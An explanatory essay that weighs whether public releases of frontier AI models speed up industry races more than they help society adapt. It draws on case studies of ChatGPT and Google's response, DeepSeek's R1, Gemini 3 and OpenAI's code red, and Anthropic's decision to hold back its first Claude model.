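# Do public releases of frontier AI models speed up races more than they help society adapt?

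## What a frontier release is, and the claims in dispute

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they must decide who may use each new model and who may know that it exists. People concerned with AI safety disagree about how to make that decision. Some hold that a public launch like that of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI put online in November 2022, sets competitors racing and leaves researchers less time to make the technology safer. Others answer that people and institutions prepare only for what they can see and try out, so a model kept private leaves everyone outside the company unprepared. A launch may have both effects, in which case it matters how large each one is.

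A frontier model can be defined by rank, as one of the most capable models of its time. GPT-4 qualified in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it by danger, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities, the paper suggests watching those that advance the state of the art, so in practice the two definitions cover similar models. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including later modifications, used more than 10^26 computing operations.

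### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Analyzing races requires a slightly different scale, because competitors can react to news of a model they cannot use. Its levels are internal use, announcement, restricted release, public release and published weights.

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron in January, and it finds security flaws in ordinary software better than any earlier model. At first only employees use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count this as deployment because the system is already doing valuable work, often with fewer safeguards than a version for customers would have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also has separate controls for research, internal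 deployment and external deployment. Rivals may hear rumours about Heron. Investors know what management tells them in private, and the public knows nothing. Governments know little more because, as Kwon and Casper point out, an internal system generates none of the user reports, press coverage and outside research that a product on the market does. SB 53 narrows this gap slightly by requiring large developers to send California's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

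This stage can last a while. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before launching it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives a rough guess of three to nine months for the typical gap between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. Meanwhile, Heron's developer can use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. So a company doesn't slow itself down by withholding a model, and its motive may not be caution. Stix and colleagues expect that leading companies may one day stop releasing their best systems so that competitors can't use them or learn from them. Public competition would then slow while companies kept racing internally.

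In March the company announces Heron, with test scores and a few demonstrations. Rivals now know that what Heron does is possible and roughly how far behind they are. Investors have a reason to put in money but can't check the scores. Officials know what to ask about. Everyone else sees selected examples, which can mislead. Solaiman mentions closed image generators whose developers showed only animals or human silhouettes, which gave outsiders no solid idea of what the systems could do.

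In April the company gives Heron to forty security firms and a few government agencies. They learn what it does to their own software and can start repairing it before an attacker has the same tool. Their reports reach officials, and their contracts give investors a first sign of demand. Rivals learn whatever leaks, and Solaiman lists some ways this can happen, including shared screens, shared passwords, and a user passing on the model's files. Google took this route with Gemini 4 Carbon in the autumn of 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that selected cybersecurity defenders had the model first, in late October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announces its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, after a restricted stage of about two weeks. California's statute does not distinguish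 between these two steps. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and must publish a report on the model by that time.

In May, the company releases Heron publicly, which means that anyone who signs up or pays can use it. Rivals buy access and test it for as long as they like, and they can learn more than the company meant to disclose. Solaiman, for example, describes how outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running tests through the paid interface. Investors see how many people pay. Users find out what Heron is good for in their own work, and some of them, including criminals, are people the company would not have thought to invite. Governments hear from all these groups through complaints, press reports and independent studies.

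The last step is to publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run Heron, study it and alter it. Rivals can build on it directly, and users can remove its safeguards. The company can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Weights can also become public by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

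Each step changes what people know and what they can do, but not in proportion. A rival's engineers may need only the test scores from March to decide that Heron matters, while a hospital administrator may need to see it break into the hospital's own records system. If this is the usual pattern, an announcement alerts competitors long before it helps anyone prepare. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay from 2023, disagrees, arguing that people who build these models already have a good feel for what the models can do, so public information mostly informs everyone else.

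Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that controlled release limits misuse but may also slow the spread of beneficial uses, including defence. For now, developers mostly decide alone how much access to give. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead.

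### Race, acceleration and adaptation

In this dispute, a race is a contest in which developers gain by being first or ahead and so are tempted to spend less on safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this temptation with a few quantities. A developer that follows safety procedures bears a cost *c* and advances at speed 1. A developer that ignores them avoids the cost and advances at a speed *s* greater than 1, but runs a risk *p* of a setback that affects only itself. A developer that ignores them half the time runs half the risk. Ignoring the procedures is advantageous when the prize for arriving first is large enough, and the extra speed great enough, to outweigh the risk.

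People say that a launch "heats up the race", and they can mean several things by it. Take two companies heading for the same capability, with invented figures:

| | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Leader's safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | month 24 | month 30 | 4 months |
| A faster race | month 18 | month 24 | 4 months |
| A closer race | month 24 | month 25 | 4 months |
| A less careful race | month 24 | month 30 | 1 month |

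A faster race leaves everyone less time, including researchers and legislators outside the companies. A closer race shrinks the lead that the front-runner could have used to be more cautious. A race can become less careful without any dates changing, although in practice skipping tests usually saves time, which is one reason people conflate these effects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, uses "acceleration risk" to cover falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms and earlier AI timelines. There may well be causal links between these effects, but the links need to be demonstrated, and using one name for all of them obscures that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended partly on their position in the race, although this result came from exploratory analysis.

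Acceleration here means that a *capability* is developed earlier than it otherwise would have been. If a rival rushes out a model it has already finished, it starts selling sooner and may cut testing, but this alone isn't acceleration, because the capability already existed.

Adaptation is any change by people, firms or governments that reduces the harm or increases the benefit from a given capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on harm. It takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, so withholding a model does not count as adaptation under its definition. In its running example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can hide employees' contact details to make the attempt harder (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails so that the attempt fails (defence), or limit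 the damage after a break-in, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones (remedy). People can adapt before or after harm occurs, and much of the dispute over releases is about how well they can adapt in advance without access to the model.

### The case against release

The argument that launches do more harm than good runs through four premises, and it needs all of them.

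1. *Launches make rivals act.* *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the mechanism: one company announces a breakthrough, and others feel pressure to answer with releases of their own. The best evidence would be internal orders, budgets or staff transfers that refer to a competitor's launch, or a product that came out ahead of its documented schedule. Mere sequence is weak evidence, because companies working along the same lines will tend to launch at about the same time anyway. Plans and chip orders that predate the launch would count against the premise. So would signs that rivals were already going flat out. The writer of the AI Futures Project's essay once expected announcements to make rivals race harder, and now thinks that they will race about as hard as they can regardless.

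2. *They bring capabilities forward by a meaningful amount.* Here one needs an estimate of two dates, with the launch and without it. Money that came in because of a launch and turned into chips, researchers and earlier training runs would support the premise. A shortage of chips that no sum could relieve would weaken it, as would several laboratories finding the same method independently. There is also the matter of overhang, meaning unused money, chips or methods that allow a sudden jump once someone decides to use them. If a launch merely causes companies to use these up sooner, progress may be slower afterwards, and part of the lost time comes back. "Meaningful" has to mean something as well: a week matters little if the missing safety work would take two years.

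3. *The resulting race is more dangerous.* Earlier dates are not enough for this unless the lost time would have gone into making things safer. Shorter tests after a competitor's launch, abandoned safety rules, or experiments in which people under competitive pressure take more risks would all speak for it. Steady or growing safety effort under the same pressure would speak against it, and so would flaws that a company repaired because the public found them. Secrecy belongs in the account too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote it and so makes public debate about the risks harder.

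4. *Holding back would have avoided this.* Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) records that the company trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of deployment; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Council on Foreign Relations that one reason for the delay was reluctance to start a race. Whether such restraint buys anything depends on who else is close. A long wait before anyone launched something comparable would favour the premise, and a competitor with a similar model nearly ready would count heavily against it. One company holding back is also a different counterfactual from all of them holding back, and evidence about the first says little about the second.

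### The case for release

Defenders of release need fewer steps, though theirs are no easier to establish.

5. *Use teaches what reports cannot.* This is the idea behind iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successive models so that developer and society learn from each. It gains support wherever users discovered a danger or a benefit that the developer's own tests had missed, or wherever people who had used a model judged its abilities better than people who had only read about it. It loses support if readers of a good evaluation do just as well. Users can also learn the wrong thing: the *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that people who grow used to a model may trust it too much and stop checking its mistakes.

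6. *Society acts on the warning.* Worry in opinion polls doesn't suffice. What would count is a law, a budget or a repaired system that someone can trace to a release, and that arrived in time to matter for the next model. California enacted SB 53 nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and a defender of release would have to show both that the launch helped to cause it and that three years was soon enough. Attention that faded, or rules that dealt only with the previous model's faults, would tell against the premise.

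7. *No safer way of informing society works as well.* The alternatives include published test results, demonstrations for officials and restricted release. The AI Futures Project's essay proposes that companies post the capabilities of their internal models on a public leaderboard and let at least ten thousand outside researchers query them under monitoring. To test the premise one would compare what each method taught people, what they then did, and how strongly competitors reacted. A restricted release that led defenders to repair their systems, with little response from rivals, would damage it; officials who ignored every briefing until the public had the product would strengthen it. Arguments for openness often slide past this step. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* offers a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times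 the costs of acceleration, but the information in question is evaluation results and accounts of what models can do, which a company could publish without selling anyone access.

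## How launches from ChatGPT to Gemini 3 moved rivals to act

Both sides of the dispute cite the launch of ChatGPT more than any other. It is also unusually well documented, because reporters obtained a memo, an audio recording and a set of slides from inside Google. The launch was itself an attempt to get ahead of competitors. A column by Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, reprinted in Picciano (2023), *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reports that OpenAI's executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks. The company had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. But some executives now worried that a rival would release a chatbot first (Anthropic, for one, had a private one), and they also wanted feedback from users. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an older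 model and put it online thirteen days after the order.

Companies can evidently react to a launch that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's executives thought they were in a race before ChatGPT's launch, which complicates the claim that ChatGPT started it.

Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted that ChatGPT would get one popular thread on Twitter.

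### Sixteen weeks from ChatGPT to Bard

ChatGPT went online on 30 November and drew a million users in five days, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users in January, a number TikTok had taken about nine months to reach. But two people who knew OpenAI's figures told Roose that it had a little over 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the lower figure because the UBS estimate rests on data from Similarweb, a firm that infers traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million users in two months was unusually fast growth, since Instagram took nearly a year to reach ten million, but the 100 million figure was the one reported around the world.

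When Brockman tweeted in December that the service had reached two million users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to delete the tweet. Two people familiar with Altman's views told Roose that he feared a regulatory backlash and inflated hopes for the next model.

Google's first public response was cautious. At a staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had long had its own chatbot, LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act more conservatively than a small startup because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur.

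A panel of senior executives that included Dean had already met privately, less than two weeks after the launch, to go over Google's AI plans. Later in December, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that management had declared a "code red", an internal order to drop other work and answer a competitor's product. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups. Managers had moved teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that handles harmful content and abuse) and elsewhere to build and release AI products before the company's conference in May.

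Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since 2019. In December 2022 they held several meetings with executives, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine. As a result, Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023 and a demonstration of a search engine with a chatbot, according to a January *New York Times* report reprinted in the Khaleej Times. The same week, Google announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs.

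Pichai disputes part of this. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast interview from the end of March, he laughed at the phrase "code red" and said he had never issued one, though other people might have sent emails announcing one. He agreed that he had asked teams to move with urgency, and said he had called the founders himself. Who used the phrase doesn't matter much, because the premise depends on orders and staff transfers made in response to a competitor's product, and Pichai's account does not contradict those.

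Microsoft moved next, announcing in January another investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion, part of it in cloud computing. On 7 February it presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted to make Google dance. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day earlier. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in a Google advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's employees were unhappy too. Fortune (2023) reported that at a meeting on 2 March, one of them asked why search should be the first big use for a technology that is good at sounding human but bad at sticking to facts.

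Bard opened to the public on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 and sixteen weeks after ChatGPT.

### What rivals learned from ChatGPT

A launch can give a rival reason to act by showing that something is possible, by showing that people want it, or by bringing new capital to the rival or to the competitor it fears. The rival may then change its priorities or lower its standard for releasing products. The ChatGPT case makes it possible to separate these reasons and responses at least roughly, though people often treat them as one effect.

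Other laboratories learned very little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible. OpenAI said on launch day that the underlying model came from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that standard tests of raw ability showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors. Google had invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, and Grant and Metz judged that its LaMDA model could already rival ChatGPT.

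ChatGPT's launch revealed a little that was technically new. OpenAI had tuned the model on conversations and on people's judgements of which answers they preferred, and Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the conversational data had a big effect. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that in 2022 Google lacked a version of LaMDA that had been fully trained in this way, and that the version he saw was too toxic to release. ChatGPT therefore showed Google's engineers that preference training could make a chatbot presentable. But OpenAI had released InstructGPT, an earlier model trained in much the same way, in January 2022, and there is no record of anyone at Google declaring an emergency in response.

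The comparison with InstructGPT comes close to a natural experiment. Throughout 2022, developers could use much the same capability through OpenAI's paid interface, a small group could use it through Google's trial app AI Test Kitchen, and the public could use it through BlenderBot, which hardly anyone liked. None of these releases made a competitor overhaul its plans. Then OpenAI put a similar model on a free, simple web page. The difference this time was the number of users. Tens of millions of people came, and Google reorganized itself within a month.

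Pichai gave a similar explanation in 2023, when he said Google had perhaps looked more at all the ways these models go wrong, whereas users saw their potential. Google had been cautious partly because it guessed that people would punish a famous company whose chatbot invented facts or insulted them, but people kept using ChatGPT even though it often invented facts.

Google also had an unusual amount to lose. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Google could protect its search business by withholding LaMDA as long as no one else offered such a chatbot, but ChatGPT's release made that same business a reason to hurry. The title of Kahn (2023), *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, gives the size of what was at risk. Companies would probably respond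 less strongly to a launch that didn't threaten their main source of income, so the speed of Google's change of course in December 2022 is a poor guide to how companies react in general.

ChatGPT's launch suggests that rivals react more to large numbers of users than to technical news. Only a public release brings in that many users, so announcing a model with good test scores would probably speed up a race less. This counts against public release, and it gives some reason to hope that a company could inform officials and researchers about a model without setting off its competitors.

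### Where the money went

Microsoft was moving toward a larger investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT launched, so the $10 billion that people usually cite as capital ChatGPT attracted can't be credited entirely to the launch. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, weeks before the launch, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more. Pichai also remembers the deal as coming a couple of months before ChatGPT. The model inside the new Bing was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had been using internally since the summer of 2022. ChatGPT's success may well have raised the price of the partnership and made it more ambitious.

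Smaller sums followed the launch more closely. When BuzzFeed, an online publisher, said it would use OpenAI's technology, its share price more than doubled. By February 2023 Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. In China, Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had once run Google's search advertising and now led a small search company, told Grant and Metz he had been despondent about ever loosening Google's grip but now saw an opening. Capital of this sort brings new companies into the race as well as pushing existing ones to move faster.

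The large investments came later. Most of the money goes into data centres and their chips, and companies report it each year as capital spending. These totals also include offices and other equipment, so they overstate spending on AI, but the trend is clear enough.

| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
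| Microsoft (years ending in June) | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, Alphabet's spending hardly rose and Meta's fell. Ordering chips and putting up buildings takes time, and Alphabet was cutting costs that winter. Even so, the table alone does not suggest that the industry had a great shock at the end of 2022. Spending starts to climb steeply in 2024. Alphabet plans to spend about $180 billion in 2026, which Pichai says is six times the level it started from.

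Confidence in the technology may also explain the climb in spending. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that a company doesn't spend on this scale unless it believes in a certain curve of technical progress. That is partly what a chief executive would say to investors, but the explanation is credible because by 2024 the companies had seen GPT-4, had paying customers, and had their own evidence that larger training runs gave better models. ChatGPT helped to create those customers, but it didn't make the larger runs work. The spending record shows at most that the launch came before the boom and supplied one of its necessary conditions, a market. How soon another product would have supplied that market is a question for the estimates of lost and gained time.

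### Faster reviews at Google

The January slides contain the most direct evidence that competition lowered a standard. Google set up a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", to press the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Teams that built AI would find ways to do their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take in a release.

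According to the slides, getting facts right and ensuring safety remained priorities for the planned search chatbot. Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output, for instance by blocking certain words, without necessarily preventing it. Google's staff had also compared the company's tools for spotting hateful, sexual or violent content with the results that OpenAI reported for its own, and Google's did worse in every category. So Google planned to speed up its reviews while knowing that part of its safety technology lagged behind. Altman, whose product had prompted the change, commented on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

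On Hard Fork, Pichai said the Green Lane was meant to remove the bottlenecks that arise when many parts of a big company move at once, and that this was not a retreat from safety. Bard's launch gave that claim some support. It ran on a small version of LaMDA because he did not want to release a stronger model before Google could handle it, a choice he compared to entering a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars. But in the same interview, ten days after Bard's lukewarm reception, he announced that Google would soon move it to more capable models, perhaps by the time the episode came out. This may have been a careful release in stages, or the reception may have quickly weakened Google's caution. Google has not published how long its internal reviews took before and after December 2022, or how many products they stopped, so the slides show that it intended to take more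 risk but not how much more it took.

OpenAI's team told Heaven that it prepared ChatGPT for release in the same way as earlier models. Everyone at the company tried to make the chatbot misbehave, as did outside groups, and trusted users had early access. Schulman said that because InstructGPT and other language models were already available to the public, ChatGPT was ready to launch as long as it was more factual and safer than those models.

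That reasoning makes each released model the standard for judging whether the next one is safe enough, and competitors can appeal to that standard just as well as the company that went first. The argument is sensible when the next model is only a small step beyond the last, as it was here, but a long series of such steps could end at a model that nobody would have approved on its own merits. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organization in New York, calls the resulting competition a "race to the bottom" and worries that products appear before anyone fully understands how they behave or how people will misuse them.

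### Shipping faster without inventing faster

Almost everything Google did in those sixteen weeks concerned products. Bard ran on an existing model. Many of the 20-odd items on the January list must have been under way before ChatGPT was released, because executives were reviewing plans for several of them within two weeks of its launch. The slides also included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a green-screen effect for YouTube and an application for displaying shoes in 3D, which Google is unlikely to have conceived as responses to a chatbot. Moving researchers to product work may also slow research for a while.

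OpenAI also released GPT-4 on schedule. It had planned the release for early 2023 before anyone thought of ChatGPT, and the model came out on 14 March 2023. So in the short run, ChatGPT's launch changed what companies sold and how carefully they checked it, but there is no evidence from those months that any capability arrived earlier than it otherwise would have.

The effect on research was slower and less direct. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The combined laboratory built the Gemini models, which Google later used to catch up. Selling chatbots also gives a company a commercial reason to pay for better models. The demand that ChatGPT revealed probably did help make models more capable, through budgets and reorganizations that needed a year or more to take effect. Many other things had happened by then, so this part of the premise, though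 the most important, is also the hardest to prove.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights, with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown that this approach worked with its model o1 in September 2024, but it had hidden the steps from users and kept the training method secret. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and developers could use it for a small fraction of the price.

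Here, proof that something was possible played a much larger part than it had with ChatGPT. O1 showed every laboratory that a model gives better answers when it does more reasoning before it responds. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later, so quickly that it may already have been working along the same lines. It then published its method with R1, so anyone with enough chips could try it.

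But the strongest reactions came a week after the paper appeared, once DeepSeek's app had climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors doubted that good models needed so many chips. By then, according to *The Information*, Meta had set up several "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built its models. Altman wrote that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

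Four days after that, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model. R1 didn't bring the launch forward. Altman had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1's release, he wrote that the final version existed and would ship in a couple of weeks. R1 didn't prompt Stargate either, though the timing was even closer. On 21 January, the day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced this plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which they obviously hadn't arranged overnight.

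R1 had a clearer effect on how open OpenAI was. At the end of January, Altman promised in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI would let users see more of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 with the change of mind. The company did so within a week. He also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about publishing its models. In August 2025 it released the weights of two language models, its first such release since 2019. A rival's launch had pushed OpenAI to share more, which is a competitive response, though not the kind people usually mean when they argue that releases speed up races.

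Large companies kept spending heavily after R1, despite the fears of Nvidia's shareholders. Alphabet announced in early February that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, and ended up spending $91 billion. If the large companies learned from R1 that training could be cheaper, they seem to have concluded that they could now get more for their money.

In Washington, R1 became a matter of national rivalry. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's products, and within three weeks members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban them from government devices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the steady fall in prices, but that the United States should still tighten its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Whereas ChatGPT had set companies against each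 other, R1 gave American developers a foreign competitor to point to, and so an argument for government help that no domestic launch could have supplied.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, three years after ChatGPT, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman told his staff that OpenAI was in a code red. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, noted that Altman's position mirrored Pichai's in 2022.

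Press accounts agree that Altman's memo told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. Other projects would be delayed, including advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a service that prepares a personal briefing each morning. Altman encouraged people to move between teams temporarily, and those responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold a daily call. The memo is about the strongest evidence one could expect that launches make rivals act, because it was a written order, issued within two weeks of the launch, that named what the company would put off.

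OpenAI may also have hurried a model, though this is less certain. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. *The Verge* had reported that OpenAI planned to release it later in the month but brought the date forward because of Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had refused. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer business, told journalists that the work had taken many months, that the extra staff had helped, and that the code red was not the reason the model launched that week. These accounts are compatible if the code red brought forward the release of a nearly finished model by a week or two. Any harm would then come from work that OpenAI skipped to release it sooner.

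Altman later played down the episode, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that code reds at OpenAI were fairly frequent and low-stakes and usually lasted six to eight weeks. He said DeepSeek had also prompted one, and that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he feared. Altman had an incentive to sound relaxed, but OpenAI did announce in January 2026 that it would start testing advertisements, so at least that postponement was short. Google's code red in the winter of 2022 was a much larger response, with new priorities for much of the company and, within a few months, a merged laboratory.

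OpenAI's alarm seems to have been about users as well as scores. Google's Gemini app grew from about 450 million monthly users in the summer of 2025 to about 650 million in the autumn, before Gemini 3 came out, largely because of a popular image generator called Nano Banana. Pichai dates the recovery of Google's public image to that period and to the earlier Gemini 2.5. The threat to ChatGPT's audience had therefore been building for months when Gemini 3 prompted OpenAI's alarm.

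By this time, no launch gave any lab a long lead. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written for the chatbot's third anniversary, compared the race to musical chairs. In April 2026, Pichai said that two or three labs were pushing each other hard, and that each found every month that it had pulled ahead in one area and fallen behind in another.

Several companies overtake one another so often that nearly every launch comes soon after a rival's, so the order of launches is almost no evidence of who reacted to whom. In two weeks, a company can choose a launch date, set the price, decide how much more testing to do and move people between teams, but it can't train a frontier model.

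A single launch probably also affects rivals less than it used to. ChatGPT had such a large effect on Google because Google already had the model and staff for a similar product but had chosen not to release one. By late 2026 none of the leading companies is holding back a comparable product for lack of a reason to sell it. Another impressive release can still make a rival reshuffle its teams for six weeks, but it can't prompt a company to enter a market it is already in.

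## Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot in 2022. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021, and they called the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had much less of a reputation or existing business to protect than Google did, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said the company delayed the release to avoid starting a race. Claude is therefore probably the best available test of whether holding back a model avoids a race, since Anthropic had a chatbot ready and chose not to launch it, and a competitor launched first.

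Sources give different dates for Anthropic's first Claude model. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 *TIME* profile, that the company finished the model in the summer, some three months before ChatGPT, which points to late August. Both can be right if Anthropic trained a first version in the spring and kept improving it, as developers usually do. The difference matters because the delay could postpone a race only while Anthropic had something to launch and nobody else had launched. That period lasted three months if counted from late August, or six to eight if counted from the spring.

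Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023, but the last few months of that wait are weak evidence of restraint, because ChatGPT was already out. Amodei says that once another company had launched, Anthropic decided that the arms race had begun and that it was free to release its own model. The remaining delay that winter was presumably due to the ordinary work of getting a product ready.

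### Reasons given in 2023 and reasons recalled later

The record closest to the decision is Anthropic's written explanation of 8 March 2023, which came at least six months later and after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research ahead of public deployment, and had begun deploying it now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. In the same passage, Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities at all.

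In the essay, Anthropic warns that rapid progress may trigger competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, but the passage about Claude does not mention a race. The connection is still easy to make. If Anthropic had only wanted more time for safety research, the quality of other developers' public models would not have mattered. Waiting for those models to close the gap makes sense if Anthropic was worried about showing the world something new.

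In his later accounts, Amodei mainly cited the risk of a race. He told *TIME* in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". In February 2026, on a podcast covered by NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave it too little time to build the systems safely. He called the episode a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had a capability that nobody had yet put on the market, and said the world had "probably" gained a few months.

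The emphasis in Anthropic's account of the decision has shifted over the years from safety research to the race. A reputation for restraint also became more valuable to Anthropic as it grew, so a sceptic could suspect that the company has improved the story. A recollection from someone who discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, counts against that. This person later described the policy as building frontier models for safety research, releasing only second-best ones, and waiting for others to move first. This is also a recollection, but the conversation took place before anyone knew what would follow.

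It is well established that Anthropic held back a working model, and fear of a race was likely among its reasons at the time. It is unknown how much that fear mattered compared with doubts about the product or the difficulty of serving customers with about 50 employees.

### The delay as a costly signal

The best-known defence of the delay came from outside the company, in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can tell what others in AI intend, given that anybody can claim to be careful. It borrows the concept of a costly signal from the study of international relations, defining it as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it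 backs down or fails to keep its word.

A signal can be costly in four ways. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It incurs sunk costs at the outset, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. Installment costs come later, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may earn them back, as it might with research into interpretable models.

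Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue it could not recover. They argue that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. They compare the delay favourably with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks that OpenAI published at launch.

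Anthropic did lose something by holding the model back. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost it billions of dollars, and Amodei says the company probably ceded the lead in consumer AI. But a signal is evidence of intentions only to the extent that the sender expected to lose something by sending it. In the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to attract tens of millions of people, and even OpenAI's own staff didn't expect it three months later. Anthropic knowingly gave up a chance of fame and revenue, which was still a lot for a young startup, but not a market as large as ChatGPT's turned out to be.

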